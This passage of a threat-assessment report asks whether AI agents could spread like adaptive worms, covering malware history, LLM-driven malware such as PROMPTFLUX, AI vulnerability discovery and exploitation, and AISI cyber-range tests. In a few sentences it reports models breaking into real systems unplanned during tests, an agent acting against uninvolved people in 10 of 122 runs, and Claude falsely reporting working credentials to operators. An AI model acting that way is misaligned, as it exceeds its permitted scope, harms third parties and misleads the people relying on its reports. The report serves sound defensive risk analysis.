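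Some worms gained new exploits over time before AI, but people had to add them, and that was slow. Symantec guessed that one full cycle of Stuxnet's development might have taken five to ten core developers six months, though this included work on the sabotage as well as the spread. The version with the USB exploit came about eight months after the first version. Even if an author made every protected machine vulnerable again every eight months, a worm with the round numbers in the earlier worked example would eventually die out, because it needed a new way into the average protected machine about every 80 days. Each update could still cause a large wave of infections before people patched.

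Defenders can also block a worm's update channel, as Iran probably did in August 2010, when machines there stopped reporting to Stuxnet's servers. If its developers are arrested or lose interest, the worm gets no new methods, however many machines it still controls, as happened with Mozi.

### Code that rewrites itself

The idea of malicious code that changes by itself is older than the internet. In Spafford's summary of *When Harlie Was One*, a 1972 science fiction novel, a scientist plans to sell a program called VACCINE that cures another called VIRUS. Noise on a telephone line then alters VIRUS, and VACCINE stops working.

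Real viruses designed to change their own code appeared around 1990. Antivirus programs then mostly looked for signatures, short sequences of code that appeared in every copy of a known virus. A polymorphic virus avoids this by encrypting its main body with a different key in each copy. It still needs a small unencrypted routine to decrypt the body, so it varies that routine too, for instance by adding instructions that do nothing. Antivirus makers responded by running suspicious programs in a simulated computer until the virus decrypted its body, and then looking for the signature there.

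A metamorphic virus rewrites all of its code for each copy, so it has no constant body to detect. It replaces instructions with others that have the same effect, changes their order and inserts useless ones. Random changes usually break a program, so the virus makes only changes that preserve what the program does. It therefore cannot discover a new exploit by rewriting itself in this way.

Fred Cohen, then a graduate student at the University of Southern California, gave viruses their first formal treatment in 1984. His definition, which Spafford quotes, already allowed for change: a virus infects other programs with "a possibly evolved copy of itself". Cohen also proved that no program can detect every virus without error. The proof is by contradiction:

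1. Suppose there is a perfect detector, D. Given any program, it always finishes and correctly answers whether that program spreads.
2. Write a program C that runs D on C's own code. If D answers "yes, this spreads", C does nothing. If D answers "no", C spreads.
3. If D says yes, C does not spread, so D is wrong. If D says no, C does spread, so D is wrong again.
4. D therefore makes a mistake about C, which contradicts the assumption that it is perfect.

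C can have access to its own code, since any program that copies itself already does. A similar argument shows that no program can always tell whether one piece of code is an evolved form of another.

This result rules out only a detector like D, which must be right about every possible program and always finish. A real scanner doesn't have to meet that standard, because its users will accept some false alarms and some misses. It can recognise every worm that has ever spread and still fail on C. The result therefore doesn't show that defence is hopeless, though people sometimes cite it that way. It also isn't specific to adaptation, since C never changes its own code.

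Disguising a worm from scanners does not help it infect a machine that has been patched against its exploit. To enter machines that used to keep it out, it needs a new capability, such as the exploit that Stuxnet's developers added in March 2010. Discussions of "self-modifying" malware tend not to distinguish disguises from new exploits, probably because both are changes to a program's code.

### Malware that consults a model

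Since 2025, some malware has used AI models while it runs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) called this a new phase, in which attackers used tools that change their behaviour mid-attack. These programs are the closest thing to an adaptive agent recorded before 2026.

PromptLock attracted the most attention, though it was the furthest from real use. In August 2025 the security firm ESET (2025) described it as the first known AI-powered ransomware, meaning malware that encrypts files so its operators can demand money. It used a freely available model to write short programs on the spot, and could copy a victim's files or encrypt them. ESET noted that the malware chose between these using predefined prompts, so its developers had written in advance what it would send to the model. The developers were researchers at New York University, as NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered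 Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* explains. Their program does not work outside a laboratory, according to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*.

Russian military hackers used LameHug against Ukrainian targets, and the Ukrainian government discovered it in July 2025, according to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025). ThreatCluster, a site that collects security news, identifies it as the malware Google calls PROMPTSTEAL. According to Dataconomy (2025), LameHug prompted a model hosted on the platform Hugging Face to write Windows commands that would collect information about the infected system. Ordinary data-stealing malware already contains such commands. Generating them on request makes LameHug harder to recognise from its code but does not obviously let it steal anything more.

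Every hour, PROMPTFLUX used Google's Gemini to rewrite the malware's code so that antivirus programs would not recognise it (SiliconANGLE, 2025). This is metamorphic code with a language model doing the rewriting. In *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, a member of Google's team called it experimental, in contrast to PROMPTSTEAL, which attackers had used in live operations. HODL FM, a less established outlet, adds that PROMPTFLUX was still in development and could not compromise devices. Its dependence on Gemini was another weakness, because Google could cut off its access.

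Google's report says such programs can create malicious functions on demand instead of carrying them in their code, and calls them "still nascent", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Malware Now Actively Deployed, Says Google*. That description was fair in November 2025. In all three programs a model wrote code, but people had decided what the code was for, and none of the reports describes a model working out how to break into another machine. The worm that Guan and colleagues tested in June 2026 did work out how to break into other machines.

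### What is left of the contrast

Guan and colleagues are right that people chose the attacks earlier worms used. Stuxnet and Conficker gained new methods, but people supplied them, and polymorphic viruses gained none. Guan and colleagues are wrong that patching a finite set of flaws was enough to interrupt earlier worms, because NotPetya and Shai-Hulud could spread with stolen credentials. Defenders have needed to protect credentials as well as patch since 1988, so an agent that makes this necessary does not add a new requirement.

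An agent's repertoire is also finite, in the sense that the agent can use only the weaknesses its targets have. But a generated repertoire differs from a fixed one because nobody can read it in advance.

This does make a captured copy less useful to defenders. Programmers at Berkeley and MIT captured copies of the Morris worm on the first night, and within about a day they knew which flaws to fix. CERT/CC could tell administrators every route it had found in Nimda. A captured copy of an adaptive agent would contain its harness, and perhaps its model and some notes on past attempts, but no complete list of attacks, because the agent works them out when it meets a target. Defenders could run the copy against a replica of their own network and fix whatever flaws it found. They would learn a great deal, but a second run might take a different route, so they could not be sure they had seen every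 attack.

The other difference is who develops new attacks. Stuxnet's developers needed months to produce a new version, and a worm gains no new attacks once its developers stop work. An agent that can produce its own attacks does not have to wait for its developers. How much this helps depends on how good the agent's model is. A weak model might do no better than a script that tries well-known flaws and common passwords, which is roughly what the Morris worm did in 1988.

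## Can AI systems find vulnerabilities nobody knew about?

By late 2026, AI systems had found thousands of real, previously unknown flaws in browsers, operating systems and widely used libraries (ready-made code that other programs build on). A few had gone unnoticed for 20 years or more. It is less clear how much this would help a spreading agent, because most of the flaws would not get it into another machine.

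Some of the evidence comes from contests and some from searches of real software. Contest organisers plant flaws themselves, so they know how many of those each system missed. Searching real software better tests whether a system can find previously unknown flaws, but nobody can say how many the system missed.

### DARPA's two contests

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has held two contests for systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. The first was the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ran from 2014 to 2016. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on the system that won the second contest, describes the first as a proof of concept. The competing systems had to find, exploit and patch flaws in simplified programs, on a computer design made for the contest. They relied on fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes, and on symbolic execution,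 which works out by logic what input would lead a program to a given line of code.

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) followed from 2023 to 2025. It used real open-source software written in C and Java, and teams could now build on large language models. The systems no longer had to break into anything, as they had in the earlier contest.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of AIxCC in *SoK*. Many of them competed in the contest or helped run it, so they are not neutral, but they had the complete competition database and are frank about what went wrong.

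Of the 42 teams that entered, seven reached the final in August 2025: Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits, Theori, All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain, Shellphish, 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse. Each had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models, and no team used up either budget. Their systems ran unattended for about 143 hours on 53 tasks, 48 of which counted towards the score. The tasks came from 24 open-source projects, including the file transfer tool curl and several programs used in healthcare. In 16 of the scored tasks the flaws could be anywhere in the code, while in the other 32 the systems had to examine a recent change, which usually narrowed the search considerably.

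Repairing a flaw earned more points than demonstrating it. A "proof of vulnerability", an input that makes the program crash or otherwise misbehave, earned 1 or 2 points. A patch earned 3 to 6 if it removed the flaw and left the program working. A system could gain up to 7 points by correctly grouping findings about the same flaw, or lose up to 7 by grouping them wrongly. It could also earn up to 1 point by correctly judging whether a warning from another tool was genuine. Late findings earned as little as half the points of immediate ones, and a system that submitted many wrong answers on a task lost part of its score for it.

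Most of the teams combined fuzzing with language models. A fuzzer starts from a few sample inputs, alters them at random, keeps the ones that reach new parts of the program, and records any crash. It is fast and needs little computing power, but it gets stuck when a program accepts only complicated input formats, because random changes nearly always break the format. Six teams therefore had a model read the code and write short scripts that produced better sample inputs.

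Five teams also used models to search for vulnerabilities directly. An agent looked for a suspicious piece of code, wrote an input meant to trigger a fault there, ran the program, and used the result to try again. If it failed, the inputs that had come close went to the fuzzer, which might alter one of them into an input that worked. Three teams also gave the agent information about which parts of the code the fuzzer had reached.

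### What the final showed

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). At the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws in the final and later corrected this to 63, so older reports give 77% and 61%. On average, teams submitted a patch in 45 minutes and spent about $152 per task. The $152 isn't the cost per flaw, since some tasks had no planted flaw and others had several.

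The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied patches for 11 of them. These 18 matter more to this report's question than the 54 planted ones. Zhang and colleagues count 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched, and do not explain the difference. On either count, every team's system found at least one real flaw.

Ordinary fuzzing, which uses no language model, found 34 of the 63 planted flaws when Zhang and colleagues ran it afterwards. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs tend to have a stricter structure. The contest systems found 22 flaws that this fuzzing missed, though in 15 of those cases the task had pointed them to a recent change containing the flaw. The models were best at working out what a fuzzer could not guess, such as an input that had to be compressed or encoded in a particular way before the program would accept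 it. They failed where the input had to pass through several steps of encryption.

The scores are a poor guide to how good each method was. Team Atlanta won by a wide margin, largely because its system kept running. One task needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably crashed the second- and third-placed teams' systems, which scored little after that. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that only applied standard techniques reliably would have come in the top three. The results therefore probably understate what the best methods could do by then and make the planted flaws look harder than they were.

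Some patches were also wrong, including 16% of Team Atlanta's and 21% of Trail of Bits', although these were among the more accurate teams. A typical bad patch stopped the crash without removing its cause. In the earlier model, a machine with such a patch may still be in the vulnerable group even though its owner has counted it as protected.

AIxCC gave its systems help that an attacker might not have. They had the source code and, for every scored task, test entry points, which are small programs that pass input straight to the part of the software under test. Most of the planted flaws were new but modelled on past ones, which favours systems good at recognising familiar mistakes.

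The largest gap is that AIxCC counted crashing a program as a success. Suppose that some odd text in the name box crashes the dental surgery's booking program. AIxCC would have accepted that text as a proof of vulnerability, but an attacker could use it only to stop the surgery from taking bookings until somebody restarts the server. To copy itself onto the server, a worm needs an input that makes the program run the attacker's instructions, and many faults never allow this.

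### From planted flaws to real ones

After the final, DARPA set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, and earned $830,000. This is a much better test than the contest, because nobody had planted the flaws. The pace was modest, since seven teams took about seven months to find them.

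AI companies soon reported much larger numbers. In March 2026, OpenAI said its security agent had scanned 1.2 million code changes in 30 days and flagged 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity problems. It did not say how many of these problems had been confirmed by people. The agent's findings had received 14 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, which is a firmer figure, though other researchers had also reported two of those flaws.

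In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model initially available only to selected partners and open-source developers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple method in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible flaws, and ran the program to check them. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, they gave each copy of the model a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. A final copy read each report and discarded the trivial ones.

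Anthropic's researchers say that, when asked, the model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and every major browser. The oldest flaw they describe was 27 years old and let an outsider crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search that found this flaw took about a thousand runs and produced several dozen other findings for under $20,000, or a few hundred dollars per finding. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. A search of FFmpeg, a video library that people have fuzzed heavily for years, cost roughly $10,000 and found a 16-year-old flaw, among others.

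AI systems depend less on source code than AIxCC might suggest. Carlini and colleagues also had the model reconstruct plausible source code for commercial programs from the version that users install, then search it for vulnerabilities. They report finding flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, and in the built-in software of smartphones. Software on devices may still be harder to search in general. Trail of Bits had to build a new system to examine the software inside medical equipment, because it is harder for models to read than source code.

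Claims by the company that sells the model need an outside check, and the best one comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, the model identified 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in a single release, Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month throughout 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Some of the flaws were 15 or 20 years old.

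OpenAI then ran its cyber model on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from November 2026, reports that one run validated 948 flaws and wrote patches for them, at a cost of $1.2 million. That is about $1,270 per flaw, several times the OpenBSD figure, but it includes the checking and the patches. People were already discussing a third of these flaws in public, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*.

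These costs are hard to compare with those of the AIxCC finalists, because Cybersecurity Dive describes the finalists' services as much cheaper and similarly effective but does not give their prices. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told it that companies might spend $50,000 or $75,000 on Claude and get very little useful information back. He was talking about a competitor's product, though Trail of Bits gives its own tool away. Either way, the sums are small for a criminal group, let alone a government.

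### How many of the findings are real?

Mozilla writes that, until recently, open-source projects knew AI-generated bug reports mainly as "unwanted slop" that looked plausible at first but took a lot of work to disprove. Then the models improved, and at about the same time people began making them test their own findings. Mozilla's system builds and runs a test case for each suspected flaw, so it can discard any it cannot reproduce.

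This works best for mistakes in how a program handles memory, because standard tools detect them reliably when they occur. Anthropic had earlier sent Mozilla 112 such reports from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were real. It works less well for errors of logic, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person, because the program does not crash and somebody has to decide whether it did what its makers intended.

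The largest set of results comes from Anthropic (2026), whose running count showed 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software on 2 November 2026. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis before anyone has checked it, so this figure is not a count of confirmed vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and judged 94.2% of those to be real.

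The false-alarm rate of about 6% is less impressive than it sounds, because the flaws counted as "real" include some that somebody else had already reported and some that the maintainers don't intend to fix, for example because the faulty code does not normally run. Anthropic acknowledges this and recommends the number of patches as a more reliable measure. By that date it had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, 3,225 of them without the outside check, and knew of 629 patches. In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches. The share of reported flaws with a known patch had therefore doubled in five months, to about 12%.

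The low number of patches made some people suspicious, including the security expert Bruce Schneier, who thought there was "something fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic would not release details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). A more ordinary explanation is that the people who maintain the software could not keep up. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes maintainers, often volunteers, who were so overloaded that some asked the company to slow down. Mozilla, which had paid staff and a system for handling reports, fixed hundreds of flaws in a month. So a missing patch is weak evidence that a flaw was not real.

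Severity is another matter, because the model does seem to exaggerate it. The evidence got less favourable as more people looked:

- In April 2026, contractors working for Anthropic agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports.
- By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be as serious as high or critical.
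- Nearly five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at findings that both the model and the software's own maintainers had rated. The model called 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about which vulnerabilities matter, so he has some interest in finding others' ratings unreliable. The maintainers' ratings are still probably the best of the three, since maintainers know how people use their software. Garrity also describes what Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, experienced. Of the model's five findings on curl, three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was an actual vulnerability. Curl is small and very thoroughly tested, so it may be unusually hard to find vulnerabilities in.

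A trial by the security company Echo supports the same conclusion. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that three leading models produced 446 findings on three widely used projects. After Echo removed repeats, false alarms, documented behaviour and problems that an attacker couldn't reach, 121 were left. Only one of these was found by all three models, and 100 were found by a single model. The low overlap suggests that many flaws remain for the next model to find, which affects whether defenders can find and fix them all.

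The main result holds despite these caveats. Even if only half of the findings labeled serious are actually serious, well over a thousand remain, and the models of late 2026 are stronger than the one that produced most of these figures.

### From a fault to a way in

A flaw only becomes a threat when somebody can write an exploit for it, and models learned to write exploits more slowly than they learned to find flaws. A test that Anthropic runs on all its models shows the gap. The model gets one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects, and researchers grade the worst crash it causes from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control over what the program does next). Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in tiers 1 and 2, a handful in tiers 3 and 4, and ten in tier 5.

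Ten is still a large change from Claude Opus 4.6, released earlier the same year, which reached tier 3 only once and never went higher. In another test, Carlini and colleagues gave each model a set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs programs inside web pages. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

An attacker may need to exploit more than one component to take control of a computer. Firefox runs each website's code in a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the machine, so an attacker who takes over that process must then escape from it. Mozilla says that a single high-severity flaw is usually not enough to compromise the browser. It also rates flaws as high-severity based on the type of crash, without trying to build an exploit, because it assumes that any flaw of that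 type might be exploitable with enough work. Several of the flaws the model found were sandbox escapes, which an attacker can use only after getting into the sandbox by some other means.

Some older defences also worked. Mozilla had changed Firefox's design to rule out a class of sandbox escapes instead of fixing them one by one. When its engineers read the logs of the AI searches, they found many attempts at this kind of escape, and all had failed.

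Mythos Preview's results on the Linux kernel are the most useful comparison for a worm. It found many flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but the kernel's layers of defence kept it from exploiting any of them remotely, even after several thousand scans. But in nearly a dozen cases, it combined two to four flaws to turn an ordinary user account into full control of the machine. It also did this with flaws that already had patches. From a list of 100, it picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts succeeded.

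OpenAI's 948 Linux flaws are also local privilege escalation flaws, which only help an attacker who is already inside the machine, as were two of Stuxnet's. They would help an agent hide or steal other users' passwords, but not break in.

Models do sometimes find the kind of flaw a worm needs, one that lets an attacker take over a machine remotely. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote an exploit that gave anyone on the internet full control of a machine running a particular file-sharing service. This took several hours, with no human help after the first request. The exploit also seems to have needed some luck, since Carlini and colleagues found that several standard defences happened not to apply to that code.

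Such flaws may be getting more common. A Google analysis found that AI-discovered flaws were more likely to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run their own programs on a machine from elsewhere (reported in Kovacs 2026, *Google*). This could be because models are good at finding this type of flaw, or because people use them to search the software where it would matter most.

AI systems are also getting better at turning faults into working exploits. OpenAI reserves its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical", for models that meet either of two conditions, one of which is the ability to find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended real systems without human help. It has given this rating to GPT-6 Astra, which it released in autumn 2026. So it would be unwise to assume that models will keep failing as they did in April 2026, for example with the Linux kernel.

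### What this means for re-exposure

The earlier model of an outbreak included a re-exposure rate, ω, the share of protected machines that become open to attack again each day. The agent can raise it only with flaws that are widespread, reachable from another machine, and exploitable. Many of the flaws described above fail on at least one count:

| Flaw | Who has it | Can a worm reach it from another machine? | What an attacker gains |
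|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, 27 years old | OpenBSD machines that accept ordinary internet connections | Yes | A crash |
| FreeBSD, 17 years old | FreeBSD machines running one file-sharing service | Yes | Full control |
| Most of those in Firefox 150 | Firefox users who have not updated | Only if somebody visits a harmful page | Usually a first step, with more flaws needed |
| OpenAI's 948 in Linux | Linux machines, depending on the flaw | No, it must already be inside | More control over that machine |

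A widespread flaw isn't necessarily useful to a worm either. Mythos Preview found a serious flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. The flaw would let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website is genuine, and so pass off a fake site as a bank's. But forging a certificate doesn't install anything on the device.

A rough formula shows how these conditions combine:

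ω ≈ d · e · f

Here *d* is the number of new flaws per day the agent can draw on, *e* is the share of those flaws it can use to break into another machine, and *f* is the average share of protected machines that each usable flaw exposes. In the worked example, the worm persisted if ω was above 0.0125 per day. If every usable flaw exposed all the protected machines, the agent would need one every 80 days. If each exposed 10% of them, it would need one every 8 days, and at 1% it would need more than one a day.

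Anthropic's models produced about 100 candidate flaws a day in the year to November 2026, so take *d* to be 100. If one in a hundred gives a way in, and each of these exposes 1% of protected machines, ω is 0.01 and the worm slowly dies out. If only one in a thousand gives a way in, ω is 0.001 and the worm dies out sooner. But if one in a hundred gives a way in and each of these exposes 10% of protected machines, ω is 0.1 and, with the other rates unchanged, the worm settles at about 23% of all machines.

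These values of *e* and *f* are guesses, and nobody seems to have measured either. The evidence does show that *d* can be large at little cost, at least for someone with a leading model and a budget. An agent running a weaker model on hijacked computers would find fewer flaws, though its author could send it more, just as Stuxnet and Conficker received updates.

The cases that would matter most are also hard to see in averages. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* described a two-month effort to fix critical vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that runs a great many websites. The security firm Calif had found a critical flaw with the help of an OpenAI model, and another firm, Wiz, independently found the same problems. The companies prepared protections before they told the public. If a worm's author had found such a flaw first and could exploit it, many web servers would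 have become vulnerable on the same day, even if their owners had installed every earlier patch.

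## Can AI agents break into networks they have never seen?

AI agents can break into networks they have never seen, at least when nobody is trying to stop them. By December 2026, two OpenAI models had taken over a well-protected test network in every completed attempt, and criminals and spies were using weaker models to do much of the work of real break-ins. Most of the real break-ins relied on stolen passwords and other weaknesses that patches don't fix, rather than on new flaws in code.

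### Why a network is a different problem from a program

AI systems that search for flaws are usually given a program and one question to answer about it. An intruder starts with much less information. Suppose the dental surgery belongs to a group whose head office keeps the records of every branch. An agent that wants those records doesn't know which machines exist, which of them can reach each other, or which hold anything useful. It has to map the network, choose a way in, and use what it finds on one machine to get to the next. It could do this by combining weaknesses that would do little harm alone. The printer's factory password might lead to a stored login for the appointment server, and head office might accept connections from that server.

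Even a small chance of failure at each step makes a long attack likely to fail. If an attack has 32 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes all 32 in about 19% of attempts (0.95³²). If the agent notices each failure and gets one more independent try, its success rate per step rises to 99.75%, and it completes the chain in 92% of attempts. Real steps are not independent, but the calculation shows why recovering from failure can matter more than being slightly better at any one step.

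Many of the steps don't rely on a software flaw, so patches can't stop them. The receptionist may use one password for everything, and the account of a dentist who left last year may still be open. Every organisation has its own mistakes of this kind, and people keep making new ones.

In the outbreak model, a fully patched machine with a guessable password counts as protected against Code Red but not against an agent that guesses passwords. New mistakes also raise the re-exposure rate, ω, as stolen tokens did with Shai-Hulud, though each usually adds only a little. A zero-day in a popular program can expose thousands of organisations at once, while a reused password usually exposes one. An agent that relies on mistakes like reused passwords therefore has to search each new network for them.

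### The first success

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI built a 32-step attack route through it, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it.

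AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete every step, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles, each of which tests a particular skill in isolation. The gap between that 73% and the 30% of attempts it finished gives some idea of how much harder it is to combine the skills.

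An attacker could still do a lot with a 30% success rate. If the attempts are independent and nobody reacts to the failures, the chance of at least one success is 66% in three attempts and 97% in ten. Nobody reacted on this range, which had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

Other results soon followed. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of the model doubled the earlier version's score and also finished Cooling Tower, a range that imitates an industrial control system. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones, which AISI took as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models.

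| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

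### Zero Energy

The last three rows come from a much harder test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security and no planted route. The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate sections for the office, network management and research. AISI built it over five months with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, helped review the design.

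The models started on a machine connected to the network, without a login for the company's systems. Their only guidance was the goal of gaining administrative control of the research section. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI's chief executive had expected the range to last much longer.

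How the models succeeded matters more here than the price. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on cryptography and operating system internals to do this. AISI had not seen such behaviour on any of its earlier ranges.

Several of the conditions favoured the models:

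- AISI had switched off the safeguards that would normally make them refuse such work.
- The network had automatic security software on its machines, but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. AISI had also turned off one group of Windows protections because they did not work well inside the simulation.
- The software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November.
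- An error in a router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, as AISI had intended.

The router error weakens the result, because the test can't show that the models would have got past the outer machines without it. The error is also a good example of a weakness that patching does not address. Specialists missed the bad setting despite spending months designing and reviewing the network with security in mind.

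The test's small scale made the agent's task easier in some ways and harder in others. Zorz notes that the range had no real users or clutter from old systems, and that it ran entirely on the company's premises, while most organisations rely on cloud services to manage logins. In a real company, an agent would have to deal with those services, but it would also find forgotten accounts and people who reuse passwords.

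Twelve successes out of twelve are fairly strong evidence about this one network. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all twelve runs. But more runs on Zero Energy would provide little evidence about other networks, which have different weaknesses.

One test on quite different systems supports the same conclusion. In October 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen tested AI agents in an isolated laboratory of industrial equipment. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the agents adapted when something blocked them and met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a machine at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes.

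Besides meeting the condition about zero-days, a model can qualify for OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating if it can plan and carry out new attack strategies against well-protected targets, from start to finish, when given only a general goal. OpenAI set this threshold before the AISI test. Zero Energy tests this ability almost directly, and AISI believes the results support giving both Astra models the rating.

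### Break-ins by people who use AI

Laboratory networks have no staff who might notice an intruder, so evidence from real attacks is a useful check. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it believed was working for the Chinese state. The group used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and got into a small number. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points per campaign, for example to approve the move from scouting to attacking, the use of stolen credentials, and the choice of data to take.

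In that campaign, Claude sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

The 80 to 90% figure is the company's own estimate, and the share of work an agent does is a poor measure of its independence. The remaining 10 to 20% might include every important decision. It might also be work that the agent could have done but people chose to keep, since spies have good reasons to decide for themselves which ministry to attack. A worm would have to operate without human approval. The Zero Energy runs, which had no human help after the start, suggest that the best models could do this by late 2026.

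Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes criminals, political activists and other spies working in the same way. In most of the operations, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. The cases are the most notable that Anthropic found, so they don't show how common such attacks are. None of the intruders used Anthropic's strongest models.

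Nearly all of these cases involved credentials. Anthropic suspects one group of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. Most of the group's break-ins started with stolen or exposed credentials. In one, the attackers went from a single developer's token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. The people directing the attacks often did not understand the network they were attacking and left the details to the AI.

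A Russian espionage group used agents to watch for signs that security products had detected its malware. When the agents found such signs, they modified and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. This speeds up an old method of evading detection, but it doesn't give the group access to new machines.

Two other cases did involve new ways of breaking in. A Chinese-speaking group, two of whose members were undergraduates, ran AI agents around the clock to look for flaws in network equipment and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. A French-speaking activist, working alone, used Claude to write an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites, and broke into at least four sites with it. The activist ran the campaign for a month on stolen keys to AI services, so other people paid for the computing.

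In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests without anyone planning it. In most cases they used basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a related failure in July 2026, when, in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge, an agent took action against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the task.

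Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sees the same pattern more widely. In November 2026, it reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI, mostly through freely available software that lets an AI model run an intrusion. It found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The AI agents search more thoroughly than people do, learn from their failures at once and cost little to run. They are also noisy, so anyone who is watching can easily detect them. The NCSC believes standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

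### How soon do attackers use a new flaw?

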